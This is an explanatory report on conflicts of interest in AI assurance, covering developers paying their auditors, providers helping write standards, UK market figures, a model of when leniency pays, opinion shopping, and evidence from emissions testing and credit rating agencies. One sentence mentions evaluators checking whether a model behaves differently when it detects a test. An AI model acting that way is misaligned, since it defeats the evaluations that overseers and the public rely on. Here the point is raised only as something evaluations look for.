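# Conflicts of interest in an AI assurance industry that is paid by developers and helps write its own standards

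## What is AI assurance, and who sells it, pays for it and relies on it?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the company that develops it, deserves trust. A developer can do some of this work itself, and can also bring in an outside assurance provider to test, audit or certify its products. People who doubt the developer's claims may accept the provider's. But many providers are paid by the companies they check, and many help write the standards they use. Credit rating agencies and accountants had problems with similar arrangements well before AI audits existed.

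Four parties matter in such a check. The developer builds the system, and the assurance provider examines it. The third party is the people who rely on the result, who are customers deciding whether to buy, insurers, investors, regulators, and members of the public who may never learn that a check took place. The fourth writes the standards, which are published documents that set the criteria or methods of a check. These writers may sit on an international committee or work for a national standards body or the assurance provider itself.

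In commercial assurance, the developer usually chooses and pays the provider, an arrangement people in the field call "auditee pays". Those who rely on the result mostly do neither. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, in which British police bought independent testing of live facial recognition for accuracy and bias from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which subcontracted a private company. Here the user of the system commissioned the check, though a user preparing a rollout may have its own reasons to want a favourable result.

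Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, who include staff of several assurance providers, expect in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a business or public agency without AI specialists could rely on a shared outside assessment instead of investigating for itself. An insurer could use one to price risks that some insurers now exclude, and a company facing a lawsuit could use one as evidence that it took reasonable care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, regards assurance as a signal to investors that a company has reduced its risk of costly failures, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. In focus groups for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 35 members of the public mostly looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word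 of mouth or a certification mark.

### One product, four kinds of check

The terms "evaluation", "audit", "certification" and "accreditation" are easy to confuse, and a seller can profit from the confusion. An invented product, SortWell, can illustrate the differences. It reads the messages that patients send to a doctor's surgery and ranks them by urgency.

An evaluation measures what SortWell does. A testing firm runs SortWell on 5,000 old messages whose urgency a panel of doctors has already agreed on, and reports that it ranked 4% of the urgent ones as routine. Deciding whether 4% is good enough is a separate step, and the testing firm may have no view on it.

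An audit compares a company's claims, systems or practices with stated criteria and ends in a formal conclusion. SortWell's developer has promised customers that the miss rate is below 5% and that a nurse rereads every "routine" message within a day. The auditor reads the logs, interviews nurses, perhaps repeats the test, and concludes that the miss rate is as promised but that nobody rereads the routine messages at weekends. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a single claim, and "assessment" to cover both evaluation and verification.

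Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. The developer wants a certificate for its brochure, so it asks a certification body to examine it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a legal study of private firms that check compliance with AI law, the standard covers who is responsible for oversight, how the organisation assesses impacts and manages risks, and what it documents. The certificate therefore concerns the company's management, but a surgery could easily read it as a certificate for SortWell, even though the certification body did not have to measure the miss rate. Langenbucher distinguishes certification from attestation, which follows a check under SOC 2, an American accountants' standard originally for cloud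 services, and produces a report instead of a certificate.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an assurance provider is competent and impartial. In the UK, the national accreditation body, UKAS, grants it. UKAS would examine the certification body that examined SortWell's developer, not SortWell itself. Accreditation for AI assurance is still limited. At the time of the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was only piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

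Actual usage is looser than these definitions. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 works on AI audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did often did not specify the auditor's position or qualifications. Developers of the system took part in 46.6% of the audits. Most of the works propose a method without applying it, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the word "audit" than of what firms sell. Still, a customer who hears that a product "passed an audit" cannot assume that anyone independent took part.

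### Who does the checking

Specialist start-ups are the most visible sellers. Langenbucher's examples include the British firm Holistic AI, BABL AI, and ORCAA, which the writer Cathy O'Neil founded. They offer expertise in particular technical questions or laws, but they have had little time to build a reputation they would be afraid to lose.

Accounting and IT-audit firms, by contrast, are well known, have long client lists and are used to formal reporting. Langenbucher notes that they also often sell consulting to the companies they audit.

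Non-profit evaluators such as METR concentrate on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Evaluators test what a model can do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack, or what it tends to do, such as whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Much of this work needs access that only the developer can give, and the two sides usually agree on the terms in a private contract.

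Some standards bodies also sell testing services. BSI, the UK's national standards body, sells an Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service that assesses clients' algorithms, models and datasets. It uses an ISO/IEC document on bias to standardise its measurements. In continental Europe, private testing houses such as Germany's TÜV companies have long certified product safety under public supervision, and Langenbucher expects them to do the same for AI.

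Government institutes also test models, at public expense. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, which developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside checks can find real faults, but it is weaker evidence about the commercial market because these institutes do not depend on developers' fees.

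### How large is the UK market?

DSIT put the number of firms supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK at 524, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy to produce it, so it is smaller than turnover. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, nevertheless presented this figure as revenue.

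The 524 firms include 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, 84 specialists, and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. Developers and in-house adopters make up almost half the firms, so the total overstates the number of outside checkers. The firms also supply consulting, training and software tools, so the billion pounds pays for a good deal besides independent verdicts. However, DSIT left out non-profits and academic institutes because they do not provide commercial services. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the billion pounds, and most of them are small. Their number rose to 84 from 17 in a 2023 government study, if the two studies defined the category in the same way.

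In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government repeated the figure of 524 companies "operating in the market" and also counted 161 "UK-based" assurance firms, a figure it attributed to the same 2024 research. The most likely explanation is that the larger number covers every firm active in the UK and the smaller one only those based there. If so, about three in ten of the firms are UK-based, and the 84 specialists, which DSIT describes as UK-based, make up just over half of the 161. This is an inference from the wording, since the government did not break the 161 down.

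Two projections of the UK AI assurance market in 2035 rest on different assumptions. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that DSIT hired to size the market, gives £6.53 billion if growth continues at roughly the rate of the previous five years, even with many of today's obstacles in place. The roadmap's figure of £18.8 billion holds only if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, because companies that do not adopt AI have nothing to assure. Starting from 2024, the lower projection implies growth of about 18% a year and the higher one about 30%. Ministers wrote "over" £18.8 billion in the roadmap's foreword but used the safer wording, "as much as" £18.8 billion, in a statement of the same day, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces.

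### Why quality stays hidden

Growth in sales is little reassurance, because customers struggle to tell a careful check from a careless one. DSIT found the quality of services unclear, and cited a World Privacy Forum review in which about 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm. Frontier Economics lists information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows much more than the other, among four barriers holding the market back. Even defence and security organisations, which have more technical staff than most buyers, told Karner and colleagues that they were confused about what providers offer.

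Assurance is what economists call a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A car owner who pays for a new gearbox, for example, rarely finds out whether the old one would have lasted. Many other products become easier to judge with use, and someone who buys a bad kettle notices within a week.

Later events reveal little about the quality of an audit. If SortWell passes its audit and a year goes by without an incident, the auditor may have been thorough, or SortWell may have a flaw that nothing has triggered yet. If a patient is harmed, the auditor may still have done good work, because a system with an honestly reported miss rate of 4% will miss some urgent messages, and the developer may have changed the software since the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.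 They add that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld bad findings.

A checker's track record builds up slowly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one product in ten has a serious flaw, and each flaw has a one-in-five chance of causing visible trouble within a year. A lenient checker receives fifty products and passes them all, while a strict checker receives another fifty and catches four flaws out of five. The chance that none of the passed products visibly fails within a year is about 82% for the strict checker and 36% for the lenient one. After a year without visible failures, a customer who initially thought either type equally likely should be only about 70% confident that the checker is strict. Even this assumes that failures become public and that someone traces them back to the check.

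Langenbucher explains that the classic argument for trusting a private checker is that it has many clients and one reputation, so no single client's fee is worth a scandal. This argument depends on the market detecting bad checks, which it cannot reliably do for many kinds of checker. The argument also weakens when one client's fees outweigh the rest.

### Independence and the two conflicts

Customers who cannot tell whether an assurance check was done well have to judge the provider instead. A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge on behalf of others also has a stake that could sway their judgement. The conflict exists even if their judgement is unaffected, so pointing one out is not an accusation of dishonesty.

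Accountants divide independence into two parts. A checker is independent in fact if it reaches its conclusion without being influenced by a stake in the result. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would see no good reason to doubt its judgement. A checker can have one without the other. An auditor that earns half its income from one developer may still write a scathing report on it, while an evaluator with no financial ties may go easy because its staff hope to work there. Nobody can inspect a checker's state of mind, so rule-makers and customers have to rely mainly on appearances, such as fees, shareholdings, and past and future jobs. The members of the public in DSIT's focus groups also cared as much about who provided the assurance as about how it was done, and would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

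However, developers know how they built their systems and where the weak points are, which DSIT suggests is why they are the largest group of assurance suppliers. An outsider starts with less information and needs the developer's cooperation to get more. Some closeness between assurer and developer is therefore useful, but it is hard to get access without the developer influence that tends to come with it.

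AI assurance has two conflicts of this kind. One is that developers pay the providers that assess them. A provider owes customers and the public an honest verdict, but the developer decides whether to hire it again. DSIT's economic analysis suggests that most users of assurance currently seek it to protect their reputations, which gives them reason to value a favourable result as well as an accurate one.

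The other conflict arises when assurance providers help write the standards they check against. They know which tests are practical, and a standard that ignored that knowledge would probably be poor. But they also gain if the standard suits the service they already sell, is easy for their clients to pass, or makes more companies need a check. A second checker can catch a provider that applies a demanding standard leniently, but if the standard itself is weak, even a careful second check will produce the same pass.

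## Why might a checker be lenient towards the company that pays it?

Suppose an assurance provider tests SortWell, the fictional product that ranks patients' messages, and finds that it misses more urgent messages than its developer promised. The provider can report this and perhaps lose the client, or it can soften the finding and hope nobody notices. A simple model shows when softening the finding is in the provider's interest.

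An adverse report raises the provider's chance of losing the client by *a*. If the client stays, the provider expects to earn *V* in future profit from it. A lenient report is exposed with probability *p*, and exposure costs the provider *L* in lost business, fines and legal claims. Leniency is more profitable when *aV* is greater than *pL*.

Suppose the client pays £1m a year and the work costs £0.7m, leaving a profit of £0.3m. With a discount factor of 0.9, the provider values each year's profit at nine-tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or £3m. If *a* is 0.4, *p* is 0.05 and *L* is £20m, leniency has an expected gain of £1.2m (0.4 × £3m) and an expected loss of £1m (0.05 × £20m), so it is profitable. Doubling *p* to 0.1 raises the expected loss to £2m and makes leniency unprofitable.

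An exposure rate as low as 5% is plausible. In the earlier example of strict and lenient checkers, a serious flaw had a one-in-five chance of causing visible trouble within a year. If someone traces one in four of those cases back to the check, *p* is 5%. But leniency comes out ahead by only £0.2m, and the model leaves out professional pride. A provider whose staff would rather give up that sum than sign a misleading report will stay honest.

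The table varies the example. The last column gives the exposure rate above which honesty pays.

| Case | Gain from leniency (*aV*) | Expected loss (*pL*) | Honesty pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | £1.2m | £1.0m | 6% |
| Exposure is twice as likely (*p* = 0.1) | £1.2m | £2.0m | 6% |
| The client also buys £2m of advice a year at the same profit margin (*V* = £9m) | £3.6m | £1.0m | 18% |
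| The provider has only four such clients in all (*L* = £12m) | £1.2m | £0.6m | 10% |
| Rivals make switching easy (*a* = 0.8) | £2.4m | £1.0m | 12% |
| Rivals make switching easy and halve everyone's profits (*a* = 0.8, *V* = £1.5m, *L* = £10m) | £1.2m | £0.5m | 12% |

Reputation matters through *L*, which is mostly the profit that a provider would lose from its other clients. A provider with few clients therefore has little to lose. If every client is worth the same and exposure would drive away *N* of them, *V* cancels out of the comparison, and leniency is more profitable whenever *a* is greater than *pN*. With *a* at 0.4 and *p* at 0.05, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would drive away more than eight clients, whatever the fee or the discount factor.

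When a checker depends on one client, *V* rises relative to *L*. The client may also control something besides money. For example, an evaluator may need a developer's permission to study its models.

The effect of competition is harder to judge. Rivals make it easier for an unhappy client to switch checkers, which raises *a*. They also reduce profits, but this shrinks *V* and *L* in the same proportion. On these assumptions, competition encourages leniency unless rivals also expose one another's bad work, which would raise *p*.

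*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) derives a close relative of this condition for credit rating agencies, which grade investments and collect fees from the companies that issue them. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency receives a private but imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. A bad rating would lower the price investors offer, so the issuer never buys one and the agency earns nothing by proposing it. This is the extreme case in which *a* equals 1. If the agency's fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation, it calls every investment good.

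That expected cost depends on how accurate the agency is. If its signal is right 80% of the time and 30% of bad investments default, an agency that ignores a bad signal has a 24% chance of being exposed. A less accurate agency has a smaller chance, because more of the investments it privately doubts are sound.

In the model, inflated ratings sell only because some investors take them at face value. Sophisticated investors realise that they learn nothing from an agency that rates everything as good. The temptation to inflate therefore grows in a boom, when trusting investors are plentiful and defaults are rare. The model also assumes that after a default investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, which Bolton and colleagues admit is somewhat extreme. The assumption would be more extreme for AI, where a patient can be harmed even after a careful check, so the true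 *p* is probably lower than such a model implies.

### How honest checkers can produce a biased result

A developer can obtain a flattering verdict even if every checker is honest, by commissioning several opinions and publishing the most favourable. The opinions are right on average, but some are too generous and others too harsh, and the one the developer publishes tends to be too generous.

If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, two opinions differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The more favourable one lies half that distance above the midpoint between them, so its expected error is about 0.56 standard deviations. This bias rises to 0.85 for the most favourable of three opinions and 1.16 for the most favourable of five.

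Suppose SortWell misses 6% of urgent messages, but its developer has promised less than 5%. In a test on about 560 urgent messages, chance alone gives the measured miss rate a standard deviation of roughly one percentage point, so an honest tester would find a rate below 5% about 16% of the time. If the developer commissions several such tests on different messages and publishes only the best, it gets a passing result about 40% of the time with three tests and about 58% with five.

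The bias is smaller if the testers share some of their errors, perhaps because they use the same benchmark. If half the variance of the error is common to all of them, the expected bias falls to about 71% of the figures above, although every test then contains the shared mistake. Readers can correct for the selection only if they know how many opinions the developer sought.

Economists call this ratings shopping, or opinion shopping when it concerns auditors. In a 2009 model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, as Bolton and colleagues describe it, agencies report their findings truthfully, which isolates the effect of shopping. Some readers don't account for issuers choosing which ratings to show, and issuers gain more from shopping when information is noisier. Bolton and colleagues' own model allows for both dishonest agencies and selective issuers. They find that two agencies serve the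 market worse than one for a wide range of parameter values, even though two ratings could give investors more information than one.

Competition does harm because it gives the issuer a second report to choose from, not because competing agencies lie more. An inflated rating is worth more to a monopoly, although a monopoly probably also has more business to lose. In the model, if the issuer must pay before seeing its rating, the agency has no reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still suppress ratings it dislikes.

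A developer can also shop for a lenient checker without commissioning a second report. It can ask five providers how they would test SortWell and hire the one with the gentlest method, which leaves no unfavourable opinion to disclose. A single checker can produce the same bias by repeating a test. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* describes how a vehicle inspector may keep testing a borderline car until it appears to pass.

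### Influence without a lie

A developer that can choose what is tested may not need to influence the result. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. SortWell's developer could ask for a test on weekday messages in fluent English, and the tester could honestly report a low miss rate without having tested messages from patients who write at weekends or in a second language.

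A narrow scope is also safer for the checker than a false finding, because it is hard to blame the checker for missing a problem that the contract excluded. In the model, this is leniency with *p* close to zero. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, and to adjust the scope when new issues emerge.

A checker that also sells advice to the developer has more to lose by displeasing it. Langenbucher considers the risk of leniency especially acute when the client's fees pay for consulting, and in the table above £2m of yearly advice triples *V*. The client can also punish the checker discreetly by letting an advisory contract lapse. Few outsiders would notice that, whereas a developer that dismisses its auditor after a bad report may have to explain why. If the advice concerns what is being checked, the checker may also have to criticise its own work. For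 example, a firm that designed SortWell's procedure for nurses to reread "routine" messages would have to do this in order to report that nobody follows the procedure at weekends.

The people inside a firm do not have exactly the same interests as the firm. A partner whose pay depends on one client would bear much of the loss if that client left, while a scandal would hurt the whole firm, possibly after the partner had retired. Langenbucher notes that it can be rational for individuals, as well as firms, to present themselves as flexible towards a client's managers. A junior tester may hope for a job at the developer, which could pay more than any promotion at the testing firm. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

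A checker may favour the company that pays it without thinking it is doing anything wrong. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that unconscious bias explains many audit failures better than corruption does. People tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports a conclusion that benefits them, especially if the evidence is ambiguous. In one of their exercises, participants used the same information to value a fictional company. Those playing the seller's auditors valued it more highly than those playing the buyer's auditors, even when they were rewarded for accuracy. The exercise cannot show how large the effect is among professional auditors, whose training and colleagues may correct the bias but whose years of contact with a client may strengthen it.

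Checking bad results slightly more carefully than good ones is enough to produce such a bias. Suppose SortWell's tester accepts a good result but, after a bad one, suspects a mistake in the set-up and reruns the test on fresh messages. Rechecking a surprising result is good practice, and the tester would defend it sincerely. But if the tester accepts the second result, SortWell's chance of a pass rises from 16% to 29%. Larger penalties would do little to prevent this, because people who believe they are being fair do not weigh the gains from leniency against the risk of exposure.

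### What happened in vehicle emissions testing

These pressures are easier to study in car emissions testing than in AI assurance, because emissions tests produce millions of comparable records. In many places, private garages test cars for excess pollution, and car owners choose the garage. The owners want their cars to pass, while the harm from a wrongful pass falls mostly on other people. Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites and found that 27 American states licensed several private firms to do the tests, while 11 used state-run stations.

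Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, examined whether Californian garages helped cars to pass inspection. The study compared garage inspections with roadside ones, in which state officials inspected about 2,500 randomly chosen vehicles a year. The roadside results had no consequences for the drivers. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, reports that private inspectors' actions cut the failure rate for similar vehicles from about 40% to about 20%. Inspectors could help a car pass by warming up the engine before the test or applying the visual checks loosely.

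Dealers were more lenient than the officials except towards recent models under warranty, whose owners would not have to pay for repairs. This is good evidence that dealers were lenient when it served the customer's interest, since a difference in testing conditions would have affected these cars too.

Garages were lenient even though they earned money from repairing the cars they failed. Over 90% of failed vehicles went back to the same firm for their retest, usually on the same day. To find out what garages stood to lose by failing cars, Hubbard followed owners who used 29 firms in the north of Fresno in 1992 and matched many of them to their inspections two years earlier. Of those who had passed at one of these firms in 1990, 72% returned to it, compared with 56% of those who had failed. Both percentages overstate loyalty because the sample leaves out owners who no longer used any of the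 29 firms, but the gap suggests an *a* of very roughly 0.16. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost the average firm $46.71 a month in inspection profits.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined competition between vehicle-testing stations, using 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations had to compete on other things. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) was associated with a rise in the pass rate of 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, or one or two extra passes for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

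Districts with many garages could have better-kept cars or more skilful mechanics, but several other comparisons count against this explanation:

- At 442 stations that inspected only their own organisations' fleets, and so had no customers to lose, pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby rivals.
- The effect was concentrated among cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate than those of newer cars.
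- It disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
- Stations in their first year responded to rivals several times as strongly as established ones, though without rivals nearby they were stricter than average.

New York garages that sold repairs as well as tests had another reason to be lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and they took their repair business with them. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, with typical gross margins of about 50%. A garage could therefore earn about $1,100 a year from a customer whose test brought in $11 or $27. Against this, the state audited every station at least once in 2010, carrying out nearly 7,000 audits in all. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, or between one and two stations in a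 hundred.

One more rival had little effect in New York, and Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue convincingly in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that this was because American garages already had many rivals. They studied over 15 million inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may operate in each local market. When it let in a new competitor, the pass rate for older cars at existing stations rose by nearly ten percentage points, with the largest rise where one firm had previously held a monopoly. On the emissions part alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations turned away about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution recorded by nearby monitors rose by about 20%.

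Chile's car inspection stations were lenient even though they had reason to be strict. Two stations that share a fixed number of drivers would both earn more by staying honest, because cheating puts their licences at risk and, if both do it, brings neither any extra customers. But each can gain customers by being lenient while the other is strict, and neither can be sure what the other will do. Pass rates began to climb at least six months before a rival opened, which Barahona and colleagues interpret as an attempt to build a reputation for easy passes in advance. Government agents visited each station about once a week but did not prevent the cheating. They could not see the manipulation directly, and a station that passes too many cars does not stand out if the others do the same.

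These numbers will not carry over to AI assurance. A car owner has little use for an accurate emissions reading, but SortWell's developer would often like to know the real miss rate, even if it would prefer a gentle published report. AI assurance providers can also compete on price, so a newcomer can attract clients without being lenient. And leniency matters less when the hidden fault hurts the client. Barahona and colleagues found no sign that new competitors led to more traffic accidents, possibly because drivers notice bad brakes and repair them even after a pass. The harm from a missed urgent message is more like the harm from exhaust fumes, since it falls on a patient who neither chose the checker nor saw the report. Where the harm falls on someone other than the client, the emissions studies are a reasonable guide to the direction of the bias, though not to its size.

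### When does reputation keep checkers honest?

Defenders of having the audited company pay reply that a checker's reputation is its main asset. Langenbucher cites a 1990 opinion by the American judge Frank Easterbrook, in a case against the accounting firm Ernst & Young, as the prime example of this view. The threat of losing that reputation is real, and Bolton and colleagues point to the downfall of another accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, as an example of how severe the punishment can be. In the model, the defenders' claim is that *L* is so large that *pL* exceeds *aV* even when *p* is small, which may well be true for a firm with hundreds of clients.

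A checker has one reputation among the companies that hire it and another among the people who rely on its reports. In California, car owners rewarded garages that had a reputation for leniency. A checker's reputation among the people who rely on its reports pushes it to be strict only if those people can affect who gets hired. Suppose that hospitals know which testers are strict and refuse products that only a lenient tester has approved. SortWell's developer then has a reason to pay for a strict tester, and testers lose clients by writing lenient reports. Similarly, in Bolton and colleagues' model of ratings, an agency that called everything good would have nothing to sell if every investor were sophisticated.

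Failures in AI assurance are hard to see and hard to trace to the check, so even a well-informed audience may lack evidence to act on. Langenbucher points out that a firm or an individual near the end of its time in the market has less reason to protect its reputation, and that the value of a reputation becomes unstable when a market is euphoric. A long record of accuracy does not guarantee that a checker will stay honest. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet in which a rating agency is honest until investors trust it, then exploits that trust by selling inflated ratings.

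The number of clients matters most for evaluators of frontier models, because so few companies build these models. If an evaluator has five equally valuable clients and would lose them all if exposed, then at a 5% chance of exposure (*p*), honesty is more profitable only if an adverse report loses the client less than a quarter of the time. A non-profit evaluator may also have donors and a public reputation to lose, which would make its loss from exposure (*L*) larger than its client list suggests.

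## What happened when credit rating agencies were paid by issuers?

Credit rating agencies grade bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, by how likely the borrower is to repay. The grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB to the riskier grades called junk. For about sixty years the agencies sold these grades to investors. Around 1970 they began instead to charge issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. The agencies did much the same work after the switch, so their history is a useful test of whether it matters who pays.

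### Why the agencies changed customers

John Moody published the first letter grades for company bonds in 1909, in a book that covered most of the listed American railway bonds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, the bond's yield, which is the return a buyer earns at the current price, rose. Investors were demanding a higher return to hold these bonds, even though no regulation referred to the grades and public information was enough to explain most of them.

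Rating agencies had difficulty getting readers to pay. *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022) explains that subscribers could pass ratings on, which photocopying made easier, and that other investors could infer ratings from price movements. The agencies decided that subscriptions could not pay for the staff they needed as bond markets grew more complex. If issuers paid, the agencies could publish every rating for free. Issuers were willing to pay because investors pay more for bonds they understand.

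Issuers could also show the agencies non-public information. Bush notes that before 1970 ratings were no better than other measures of risk, because the agencies used the same public information as everyone else. By 2011 issuers had paid for 99% of the outstanding ratings from officially recognised American agencies. The new arrangement was profitable for the agencies, and Moody's profit margin reached 49% in 2017.

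### Ratings become part of the law

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, began using ratings to set how much capital stockbroking firms had to hold. It accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised, and the first three were Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Other rules came to rely on ratings too. Senator Carl Levin, who led a Senate investigation of the agencies, explained that ratings helped to determine how much capital a bank needed, and that some pension funds could hold only investments rated BBB or better, known as "investment grade" (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010).

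An issuer therefore needed a good rating even if investors thought it worthless, because the rating determined who could buy the bond and how much it cost them to hold it. Bernstein and colleagues note that under such rules a rating can have a large effect even if it conveys no information about risk. This weakens the argument that reputation keeps a checker honest. If regulation guarantees much of an agency's business, the agency loses less when it is exposed, so *L* in the earlier model is smaller. Levin added that American law did not then let investors sue an agency even for a reckless rating, which reduced *L* further.

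### How a mortgage security got its AAA

These incentives mattered most in the market for mortgage securities, which grew rapidly in the early 2000s. The SEC's *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008) describes how these securities worked. A trust bought several thousand home loans and raised the money by selling claims on the borrowers' repayments. It divided the claims into layers called tranches. Losses from unpaid loans fell on the lowest tranche until it was worthless, then on the next one up.

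Suppose the loans are worth $100m and the top tranche is $70m. Its holders lose nothing until losses pass $30m. If the bank arranging the deal can get a AAA rating for an $82m tranche instead, that $30m cushion shrinks to $18m. If AAA investors accept 5% interest and the others want 7%, moving $12m into the top tranche saves $240,000 a year in interest. The bank therefore wants the largest AAA tranche that an agency will allow.

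Banks also pooled lower tranches from many deals and divided the pool again to create collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). This could turn BBB tranches into mostly AAA securities, provided the tranches were unlikely to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 tranches, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its AAA investors are safe unless more than 30 fail. The chance of more than 30 failing is below one in ten million if the failures are independent, but 10% if every tranche depends on national house prices and they all fail together. Agencies had to choose an assumption between these extremes, with little data on the newer kinds of mortgage.

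Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how a CDO got its rating:

1. The bank's staff had free access to the agency's rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating.
2. The bank sent an outline of the deal to one or more agencies. The sales documents typically made the sale conditional on minimum ratings, and a bank that could not get them had to redesign the deal.
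3. The agency's analysts and the bank discussed the assumptions. The pool was often incomplete, so the analysts had to work from a projection of what it would contain. If the two sides could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.
4. The agency issued preliminary ratings while the bank was looking for buyers, and the sale then closed.

Adam Lashinsky reported in *Fortune* in October 2007 that the agency's fee depended on the sale going through. This is close to the extreme case in Bolton and colleagues' model, where an agency earns nothing if the issuer dislikes the rating it proposes.

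The agencies also depended on a small number of clients. SEC staff reviewed 368 CDOs built on mortgage securities and found that 11 arrangers had arranged 92% of them, according to the finance magazine *CFO*. The 12 largest arrangers of CDOs were also among the 13 largest arrangers of ordinary mortgage securities. An agency that refused one deal could therefore lose a lot of other work.

Some staff wrote openly about this pressure. In an August 2004 email included in the U.S. Senate exhibits, an S&P employee announced a meeting about "adjusting criteria" for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". Levin quoted an S&P analyst who complained of having to "massage" the figures for risky mortgages "to preserve market share". S&P tightened its mortgage model in July 2006, requiring a 40% larger cushion against losses for BBB subprime securities, but did not retest the securities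 it had already rated. Moody's did not retest its old ratings either.

Investigators choose the most striking emails, so those emails cannot show how common the pressure was. Griffin and Tang observe that the SEC examined over two million emails and that the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing ones.

By April 2010, the agencies had cut to junk 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007, according to Levin. Payment by issuers was not the only reason the ratings failed. House prices stopped rising, many loan applications were fraudulent, and the agencies had never used their models on mortgages like these before. An agency paid by investors might have made many of the same mistakes.

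### Did the change of payer affect the ratings?

The cleanest evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were paying S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The rise cut the issuers' interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved them $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

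A general improvement in bond safety would have raised Moody's ratings too, so it cannot explain why S&P's caught up. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This is good evidence that the change of payer raised S&P's ratings, but it does not show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, or issuers may have given it reassuring information once they became clients.

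Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when Fitch became a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport. Because of this variation, they could compare S&P's and Moody's ratings in industries where competition had grown a lot with those where it had grown little.

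Where Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

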